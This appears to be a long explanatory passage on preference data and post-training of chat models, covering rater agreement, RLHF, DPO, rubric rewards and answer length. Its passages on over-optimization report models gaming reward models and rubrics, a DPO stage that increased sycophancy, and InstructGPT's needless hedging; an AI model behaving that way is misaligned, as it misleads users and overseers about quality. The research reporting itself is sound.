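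The sizes are hard to compare because the units differ. Annotators for Community Alignment chose one response out of four, which gives three pairs per choice and up to 700,000 in total. Each pair in HelpSteer3-Preference combines the judgements of three to five people. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at once, which produced 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Those pairs are closely related, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

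The number of choices per person matters too. The median rater made 67 in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Arena's early voters averaged fewer than three, too few to learn much about anyone's tastes.

Zhang and colleagues call their dataset, Community Alignment, the first apart from one safety dataset to have several people judge the same prompt, but HelpSteer3-Preference already had several people judge every pair of responses. Community Alignment does use more raters on 2,582 of its prompts, with at least 10 for each.

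### Why agreement rates don't form a ranking

OpenAI's early work on summaries is the usual point of comparison for agreement between raters. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired people to choose the better of two short summaries of a Reddit post. The table lists these raters' agreement rates next to Anthropic's and InstructGPT's.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement rate |
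|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and its workers | About 63% |
| InstructGPT's training labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| Other InstructGPT labelers, whose choices OpenAI did not train on | 77.3% |
| Summary labelers and researchers, on one subset | 77% |
| Summary labelers and researchers, across the training data | 73% |
| Summary researchers with each other, on the same subset | 73% |

The 77% agreement for OpenAI's summary project comes from one part of the data, summaries by a single model, which the researchers used because they had judged more of it themselves. Their estimate for the whole training set was 73%, about the same as for InstructGPT. They also left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent, and those are the hardest to agree on. The figures are therefore not good evidence that Anthropic had the worst raters and OpenAI's summary project the best.

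The tasks also differed. A labeler comparing two summaries can check them against the original post, whereas Anthropic's workers talked about anything they liked. Even within the summary project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

Training pushed agreement rates up further. Stiennon and colleagues answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room, showed them where they disagreed with others, and dismissed the lowest performers. The agreement rate therefore partly measures how well the labelers had learned the researchers' idea of a good summary. Anthropic, in contrast, deliberately let workers decide what "helpful" meant. Screening does not guarantee agreement. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a test to get the job, but they agreed with each other less often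 than the other group, who had not taken it.

Anthropic's 63% is also imprecise. It comes from about 320 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the rest of the test data.

Filtering can make agreement look much higher. HelpSteer3-Preference has a weighted kappa of 0.89, which would normally indicate excellent agreement, but Wang and colleagues give their filtering as one reason it is so high. For each pair of responses, they keep the three scores that agree most and record their rounded average. If even those three differ by more than two points, they remove the pair. Suppose five people score a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang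 and colleagues would keep 1, 2 and 2 and record a score of 2, with no sign that two of the five people clearly preferred the first response.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B. Perhaps B contains a dead link that the other 40 didn't try, or perhaps they prefer B's detail to A's brevity. The recorded votes are the same either way. If the link is the reason, everyone should get A, including those who chose B. But if the raters differ in how much detail they like, giving everyone A would leave 40 people with an answer they like less.

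Discussing disagreements is one way to separate mistakes from differences in taste. When OpenAI's researchers discussed their comparisons of summaries, their agreement rose to about 95%, compared with 65–80% without discussion. Much of their disagreement must have come from details one of them had missed or rules they had not yet settled. Discussion is an imperfect test because people may give way to a colleague or adopt a common rule without changing what they like.

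Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than mistakes. Kirk and colleagues looked for nearly identical questions from different PRISM participants, such as whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious people had asked. They found that people preferred different responses even when the question was the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of users struggling with a loss, some of whom may want words about faith and others secular comfort.

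People can also disagree because they want the answer for different purposes, as with the crossword solver and the curious child who ask about Venus. A contractor with good taste who has to guess why a customer asked may guess wrong and choose the response that is worse for that customer. A few words from the customer about their purpose would correct the guess.

Most datasets can't separate these causes. Each Arena prompt gets a single vote, so we can't tell whether a second person would have disagreed. Wang and colleagues had several judgements per pair, but they removed pairs with strong disagreement, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. That is reasonable for a dataset meant to train one model for everybody, but it discards the cases that someone studying differences in taste would need.

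### Whose preferences the data contain

The people behind these datasets rarely represent users as a whole. Of the OpenAssistant volunteers who answered a survey, 89.1% were male, and their median age was 26. The survey got only 270 responses and went out through the project's online chat channel, so it may overstate how alike the volunteers were. A few very active volunteers also contributed much of the data. In Anthropic's survey, 82% of the general workers were white, and none of the 28 regular workers who answered was over 54.

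PRISM includes samples from the United States and Britain matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Community Alignment has subsets balanced in the same way for all five of its countries, with 2,215 people in total. This is a clear improvement, although people who take paid online work may still differ from others of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

Recruiting more varied raters doesn't help much if all the responses are alike. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by surveying 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was a model's ordinary response, and the researchers had written or edited the other three to differ in values, for example with a traditional answer, a secular one and a balanced one. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then collected answers to the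 same prompts from 21 language models. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and the range of their scores matched only 41% of people's.

The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. The main analysis left out every case where someone chose the model's ordinary response, so it gives less weight to people who were happy with what models already write. Offering people sharply different answers also makes their choices look more varied. But the researchers' practical point doesn't depend on the exact figure. When they drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually couldn't choose it.

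To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They then tried to train models towards each of four kinds of values. Training on ordinary responses, even from 21 different models, produced little improvement over the originals. Training on the deliberately varied responses raised win rates to between 70% and 90%. A language model picked the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that variety makes values easier to learn, but it doesn't show that people liked the trained models better. Community Alignment uses the same method, with three varied responses and one ordinary one at the start of each conversation.

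### Averaging raters or modelling them separately

Averaging is a good way to deal with mistakes. In the summary project, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labelers agreed 77% of the time. If each labeler had an independent 72% chance of matching the researcher, the majority would match in:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 ≈ 81% of cases

The gain was smaller than that, so labelers must often have disagreed with the researcher on the same pairs. Either the labelers shared a mistake or the researcher had made one, and adding more labelers would not correct a shared mistake. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per pair so that they could cover more pairs with the same labour.

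Different people's choices also have a lot in common. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. If each person's taste were largely private, the second figure would have been much lower. (All of these people worked for the same company under the same instructions, so strangers might have less in common.)

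Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew between 10 and 100 people from PRISM's American and British samples, took the model each group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a worse model, which is an argument for averaging over more people. Who was in the group also mattered. In the American sample, groups of 100 white participants chose well for the population as a whole but worse for people who were not white.

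When American participants compared up to four models, no model was the favourite of more than 45% of them. This is well above the 25% expected from random choice, so people did share some preferences, but most would still have picked a different model. The ranking of the 21 models also varied by region. Mistral 7B rose seven places among African participants, and Llama 7B fell seven among Asian participants. Some of this movement is probably chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a lot.

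Modelling groups separately would help with differences like these, but a person's country or age group only roughly predicts what they want. The survey by Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within all five countries. A model of "the French user" would therefore still average over people who disagree.

Arena's votes provide some support for modelling individuals. Fradkin and colleagues fitted a formula in which the value of a response depends on its accuracy, its style, the model that wrote it and the user's tastes. These values predict choices as strengths do in the Bradley–Terry model, but they can differ between users.

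The researchers then simulated a router, a program that chooses which of ten models' responses to show. They compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample.

| What the router used | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 54% |
| The user's tastes alone | 55% |
| The prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |

These are predictions from the fitted formula, not votes on a working system, and they assume exact information about each user's tastes. When the researchers simulated learning those tastes from 40 choices, the router achieved 58% of the predicted improvement over using the prompt alone. The median rater in Community Alignment made more than 40 choices, so collecting that much data about one person is feasible.

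Using the knowledge takes more computation, because the router needs all ten responses before it can choose. When it had to pick a model in advance, its win rate fell to 54% at best. Describing the user's tastes in the prompt took less computation and did slightly better than the full router in a test on 100 prompts, with a win rate of 68% compared with 65%.

Personal tastes may also include habits that a developer would not want to encourage. The personalised router chose models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the formula allows some users to give accuracy no weight. Links accounted for 42% of the gain from describing tastes in the prompt. The formula treats the presence of a link as a matter of style and doesn't check whether the link works, although Anthropic's workers had often preferred links that didn't work.

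## Training a model on human preferences

Developers mostly use a preference dataset in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Alternatively, they train the chat model directly on the choices, without a reward model. InstructGPT is the best-known early assistant built with RLHF, and most later methods are easiest to understand as changes to its training procedure.

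### Why GPT-3 often didn't answer

OpenAI started from GPT-3, whose largest version had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, and it often continued a request instead of answering it. Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It wrote three more story assignments, none of which included a frog. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

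Both responses are reasonable continuations, one of a worksheet and the other of an exam. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the question about code roughly half the time. Users could also improve their chances by putting a few examples of questions and good answers before their own request. (Two of the researchers held a contest to write the best such opening, with an hour each.)

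### InstructGPT's three steps

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. For the earliest version, the contractors also had to write the prompts, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. After one pass through the examples, the model was already getting worse at predicting examples it hadn't seen, but the researchers made 16 passes because people's ratings of its responses kept improving.

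In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model was a copy of a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. They also tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters, but its training could be unstable.

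The third step was reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts, with no human judgements. The reward model scored each response in place of the contractors, and it could score far more responses than 40 people could read. Developers can repeat the last two steps with rankings of the improved model's responses, although most of InstructGPT's rankings were of responses from the models trained by imitation.

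### From a choice to a loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model fits its training data, and training adjusts the model to lower it. The reward model's loss comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a response of strength s_w beats one of strength s_l with probability s_w / (s_w + s_l). Let the reward r be the natural logarithm of the strength, so that s = e^r. Then:

P(w beats l) = e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

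The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. As with Arena's votes, the best rewards are those that make the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms turns the product of all the probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the largest value into the smallest. Each pair then contributes:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the reward of the response the rater preferred, and r_l is the reward of the one they rejected. Arena fits one strength to each model, but a reward model has to calculate a reward for any response to any prompt, including responses that nobody has compared.

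Suppose the reward model gives the explained answer about Venus a reward of 1.2 and the flawed answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a rater will prefer the explained answer. If the rater does, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks the flawed answer, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

Training then raises the reward of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the choice. This value is 0.31 for the expected choice and 0.69 for the unexpected one, so the unexpected choice changes the reward model more than twice as much, even if the rater made it only because they didn't know which planet is closest to the Sun.

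Ouyang and colleagues treated all the pairs from one prompt's ranking as a single training example and averaged the loss over them to avoid overfitting on closely related pairs. This also saved computation, since the reward model had to process each response only once.

Only the differences between rewards are meaningful, as with Elo scores, so the researchers shifted the rewards to make the contractors' demonstrations average 0.

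Reward models can learn a good deal about content from such data. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8% of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1%. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. However, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by only about 1.8.

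### The reward, the penalty and the old text

In the third step, training makes the following quantity as large as possible, on average:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] + γ log π(old text)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to y. The probability that the model gave to y after the first step, supervised fine-tuning, is π_SFT(y|x). The coefficients β and γ weight the second and third terms.

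The first term is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The penalty lowers the reward when the model has become much more likely to write a response than it was before. If the reward is 1.2, β is 0.1, and the response is now 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of 20, or about 0.3, which leaves about 0.9.

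To cancel the whole reward, the response would have to become about 163,000 times as likely. Because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, a 100-token response would reach this with an average increase of only 13% per token.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from settling on one kind of response to everything, and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model learned from. A reward model trained only on ordinary summaries may give a very odd one almost any score.

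The third term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text from its original training. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call such a drop in performance an "alignment tax". Mixing in text from the original training made the drops smaller on all the tests, though it did not eliminate every one, and worked better than raising β.

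OpenAI trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A separate network predicts the reward, and PPO makes a response's tokens more probable if the actual reward is higher than predicted and less probable if it is lower. PPO also limits how much the model can change in one update. In all, the training requires four models: the one being trained, a frozen earlier version of it, the reward model and the network that predicts rewards.

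### What the training changed

Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI had earlier found a similar result with summaries. People preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation.

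The table shows how often contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models of the same size.

| Opponent, with 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations | 73% |

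The last row is the most informative about preferences because the opponent had already learned by imitation how to answer, so the 73% mostly measures what the rankings and reinforcement learning added. FLAN and T0 probably had weak results because classification and questions with definite answers made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

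The people who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned only those 40 people's tastes. To check this, the researchers had the models judged by contractors who had supplied none of the data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT made up less, too. On closed tasks, where a response should use only information in the prompt, such as summarizing a text, the share of responses with invented content fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its answers were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. (The smallest InstructGPT was an exception and did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its size.)

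The gains in safety were smaller and depended on the prompt. When asked for respectful language, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

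Some of InstructGPT's remaining faults came from the training itself. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. It then discussed the weight of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect that the model gave such long, hedging answers to simple questions partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets and would pull the cannonball in. A rater comparing the two responses would have good reason to prefer InstructGPT's.

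InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories that it attributed to "some experts". It did worse when a request contained several conditions, such as a request for ten films from the 1930s set in France.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model only approximates people's choices, and a chat model that trains against it for long enough will learn to exploit its mistakes, which is called over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training a series of summary models against the same early reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to weak, and asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted otherwise. Eventually its scores were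 negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Part of the reason is the same selection effect that inflates the best of several Arena scores. Suppose each reward is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Among responses whose reward is 2 points above the mean, true quality then averages only 1 point above its mean, and error accounts for the other point. Under these assumptions, quality still rises with the reward, though half as fast, so the selection effect can't explain an actual decline in quality. A decline requires the errors to get worse as training goes on, most likely because the model's responses become less like the ones people compared.

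Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with those of a large "gold" reward model, which they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

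They did this both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The average gold scores, measured from the original model's, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

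Here α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly errors offset that improvement. This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α / 2β and then falls. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means keeping the best of about 148 responses. Choosing from more would make the average chosen response worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

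Larger reward models and more data both raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. At any distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a penalty limits the harm a bad reward model can do but does not improve the reward model.

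How much more data helps is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. From a simplified mathematical model, they derive that the best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If K is small, the model can't change enough to use the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, further change brings no gain and risks exploiting errors. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M from about 2.5 to 3.6, so by this formula 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%.

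Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data over the same range, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters in place of people. For their smallest reward models, the formula explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57% for a formula in which improvement is proportional to the amount of data. Log M without the square root fit those models almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

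However, this kind of noise is random, and more comparisons won't remove a mistake that many raters share, such as preferring responses with broken links.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on people's choices without a reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, starts from the first two terms of the objective above, the reward and the KL penalty. The best possible solution to that problem has an exact formula:

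π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the original model, also called the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The table applies this formula to the three answers about Venus, as if they were the only possible responses. The rewards and starting probabilities are invented, and β = 0.5.

| Response | Original probability | Reward | Best new probability |
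|---|---|---|---|
| One-word answer | 50% | 0 | 12% |
| Explained answer | 30% | 1.2 | 78% |
| Flawed answer | 20% | 0.4 | 10% |

With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, the explained answer would have a probability of over 99.9%. Nobody can use the formula this way for a real prompt, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

DPO gets around this by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives:

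r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

So if we know how far a model has moved from its original probabilities, we can work out which rewards it would be the best solution for. In the table, the first term is 0.48 for the explained answer and −0.32 for the flawed one. The difference of 0.80 equals the difference between their rewards, because the unknown Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels out.

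The reward model's loss uses only such differences. Putting the new expression into it gives the DPO loss, where w is the preferred response and l the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

Every term in this formula is computed from the chat model and its frozen original. When training starts, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. With the probabilities in the table, the loss is 0.37 when a rater prefers the explained answer to the flawed one, the same as in the reward model example. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the effect is stronger when the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. In the experiments, a cruder version without this weighting could make the model's text incoherent.

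DPO needs no reward network, and the model doesn't have to write new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues report that it matched or beat PPO on summaries and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. But DPO still assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices, and it still trains the model on their mistaken choices. It also uses only the pairs in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score the chat model's new responses.

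Removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimization either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with DPO and two similar methods. As the models moved further from the original, their win rates rose and then fell, as they had with reward models. When the penalty for moving away was weak, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. GPT-4 judged the summaries, so the results do not directly measure human preferences.

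In the same experiments, the accuracy of a DPO-trained model at predicting the recorded choices had almost no relation to how good its summaries were, so it was little help in finding the peak. The DPO loss can also fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Developers therefore have to read or judge the responses themselves to know when to stop training.

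### Checkable answers and written criteria

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward when its answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests. *K2-Think* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a training process that moves directly from imitation to RLVR, using nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. This process suits a model intended for hard problems with definite answers.

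Other developers combine the two. The open model Olmo 3 was trained by imitation, then DPO, then RLVR, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after imitation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a fixed rule supplied 125,000 of the DPO pairs and a GPT model judged another 125,000, so the pairs were mostly not records of human choices. The mathematics of preference training is the same whether or not the preferences come from people. The DPO stage also more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter version told users what they wanted to hear.

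For requests whose responses no program can check, some developers now use a rubric for each prompt instead of a single reward. A language model usually scores the response on each item in the rubric, and a program combines the scores into a reward. A rubric for the Venus question might give one point for naming the planet, two for a correct reason and none for confidence. The flawed answer would then score lower than the explained one, provided the language model knows that Mercury is closer to the Sun than Venus.

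DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went furthest in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which gives only a number, with rubrics and a model that reasons in writing before it gives a score. The chat model itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and answer at the same time. According to the report, this needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. One company's report doesn't establish an industry-wide change, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites other recent technical reports with similar mixtures of rubrics, model judges and programmed checks.

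The different rewards make up for each other's weaknesses. A reward model can score any response, but it needs many human choices and its scores are hard to explain. A check is reliable but only works when a response contains something to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that developers can also use rewards for style or length, which are unrelated to correctness. Even a model trained on mathematics may therefore write in a way that reflects someone's taste.

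Rubric training still uses human preferences too. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model learns to write the criteria and another to apply them, and both earn a reward when the verdict matches the human preference recorded in a dataset of pairs. Human choices are still the standard, but they influence the chat model less directly.

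A model can also over-optimize for a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubrics and found that judges with the rubric favoured the trained model, while judges without it favoured the original, even when a stronger model had done the marking. A rubric makes it easier to see what the training rewards, but the model still learns to satisfy the rubric, which may leave out something readers care about.

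## Short answers and long ones

A rubric for the Venus question would have to specify how much an answer should explain. Raters have to decide this too whenever they compare a short response with a long one, as do the developers who train models on the raters' choices. In 2020, people liked a chat model much better after its developers forced it to write longer replies. By the end of 2025, many chat models were adding whole paragraphs to answers that needed one word.

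### Four kinds of answer

Length alone doesn't make an answer good or bad. It matters how much useful information readers get for the amount they have to read:

- A terse answer is quick to read but leaves out something the user needs.
- A concise answer gives the user what they need in few words.
- A substantive answer is longer, and the extra text is useful, for example because it gives a reason or a warning.
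- A verbose answer takes more reading than its information requires.

Different users find different answers useful. "Venus." is concise for the crossword solver but terse for the child who wants to know why. The child gets more substance from the explained answer, though the crossword solver may find it a little verbose. The extra text in the flawed answer is harmful because it gives a false reason.

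Here are three less tidy requests. The second concerns Git, a program that stores successive versions of computer code, each called a commit.

| Request | Terse | Concise | Substantive | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I pay off my credit card or save?" | "Pay it off." | "Pay it off first. The card almost certainly charges more interest than savings earn." | Adds that a small reserve will keep the next repair bill off the card | Also defines interest and remarks that everyone's finances are different |
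| "How do I undo my last Git commit?" | A command that also deletes the work in the commit, with no warning | A command that keeps the work | Adds a safer command for a commit that colleagues have already downloaded | Also explains what Git is and lists six related commands |
| "How do I get rid of a mole?" | "Use a trap." | "In your lawn or on your skin?" | A line of advice for each case | A page of advice for each case |

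The terse Git answer could make someone lose an afternoon's work. The concise reply about the mole contains no information, but it helps the user get the right answer without reading the wrong one first. The user does have to send another message, so if one meaning is much more likely than the other, the model should probably just answer.

Rating scales for length don't always measure whether the length is useful. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues published for their annotators include a scale from 1 (succinct) to 5 (verbose), relative to what the prompt asked for. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, a response that restates the question and explains the "yes" counts as verbose. A response can get a 5 for either repetition or "rich and insightful detail", and a wrong answer can still get a 1.

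### BlenderBot's minimum length

Early neural chat models gave short, empty replies because those were the most likely. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* tested a blunt remedy in BlenderBot, blocking the end token until the reply reached a minimum number of tokens. Raters then compared self-chats with and without the minimum on the long-conversation question, making about 140 comparisons for each setting.

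| Minimum length in tokens | Win rate against no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 82% |
| Varied between 5 and 20 | 69% |
| Varied between 10 and 40 | 81% |

For the last two rows, the developers trained a second network on human conversations to predict how long the next reply should be, and used its prediction as the minimum length. This made the lengths more natural, but it complicated the system and did no better than a fixed minimum of 20, so they kept the fixed minimum.

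In conversations with people, a minimum reply length raised BlenderBot's average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, so the model usually stopped soon after reaching the minimum. Meena averaged 10.4 tokens, and people talking to each other averaged 18.0. The minimum also raised BlenderBot's win rate against Meena from 50% to 75% when judges chose which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation, and from 46% to 65% when they chose which sounded more human. Against conversations between two people, its win rate on the long-conversation question rose from 21% to 49%.

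People also wrote longer messages to the version with the minimum, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3. The developers see this as a sign of interest, although people may simply match the length of the messages they get.

The minimum even affected which type of program looked best. A program that selected from replies written by people beat a small version of BlenderBot 67% to 33% when BlenderBot had no minimum. In a later test with the minimum, BlenderBot won 71% to 29%. (The first test used self-chats and the second used conversations with people, so the minimum may not explain the whole change.)

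These large effects don't show that people like length for its own sake. A program that can't stop after "I don't know" has to add something or choose a different reply, so the minimum length also changed what the replies said. The conversations were also small talk, where people welcome an extra question about their hobbies and don't need a quick answer to a factual question.

The gains from raising the minimum length stopped somewhere between 20 and 40 tokens. With 140 comparisons, the standard error is about three percentage points, so 83% and 82% are effectively the same. The developers warn that a program whose replies are too long seems to waffle and not to listen. Their test didn't find the length at which this starts, because the longest minimum they tried was only about 30 words and did no measurable harm.

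Length also explains only part of BlenderBot's advantage over other models. *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (Shuster, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared Microsoft's DialoGPT with a version of BlenderBot that could also discuss pictures. Giving DialoGPT the same 20-token minimum length raised its win rate from 17% to 29%, which closes about 120 points of a 275-point Elo gap.

Automatic scores did not help in choosing a response length. When Shuster and colleagues lowered their own model's minimum length to 5 tokens, its BLEU score for conversations about pictures rose by 20%, but raising the minimum to 50 increased its score on ROUGE, another measure of word overlap, by nearly 40%.

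### Long answers to simple questions

Five years later, the more common complaint was that chat models wrote too much. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduced YapBench, a test of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Of these, 126 are questions about a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 are requests for one line of code. The other 60 are messages with no clear meaning, such as "it doesn't work" or a row of emoticons, where the model should just ask what the user wants.

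For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score is the number of characters it adds:

excess = max(0, length of the response − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The overall score is the average of the medians for the three kinds of prompt. Formatting marks don't count, and neither does reasoning that the user doesn't see. The researchers tested 76 models, counting some twice because they ran them with and without reasoning. This is a selection of the results:

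| Model | Overall excess | Unclear messages | Facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

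GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest excess of all, but newer chat models were not consistently wordier. Across 57 models, the correlation between release date and excess was only 0.21, so release date explains about 4% of the variation. Some models had several times the excess of others released within months of them, so developers evidently have a good deal of control over it.

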